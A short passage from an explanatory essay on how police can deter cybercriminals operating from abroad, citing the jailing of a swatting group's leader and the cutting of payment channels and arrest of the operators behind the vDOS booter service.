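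Countries can sometimes punish offenders who operate from abroad. An American judge imprisoned Thomasz Szabo, who had led his swatting group from Romania. Operators are harder to punish in countries that refuse to cooperate, especially if the government finds their crimes useful, as Russia's does with sabotage.

Police can still reduce Y, these operators' gain from the crime. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. But vDOS probably remained profitable until Israeli police arrested the two men who ran it.
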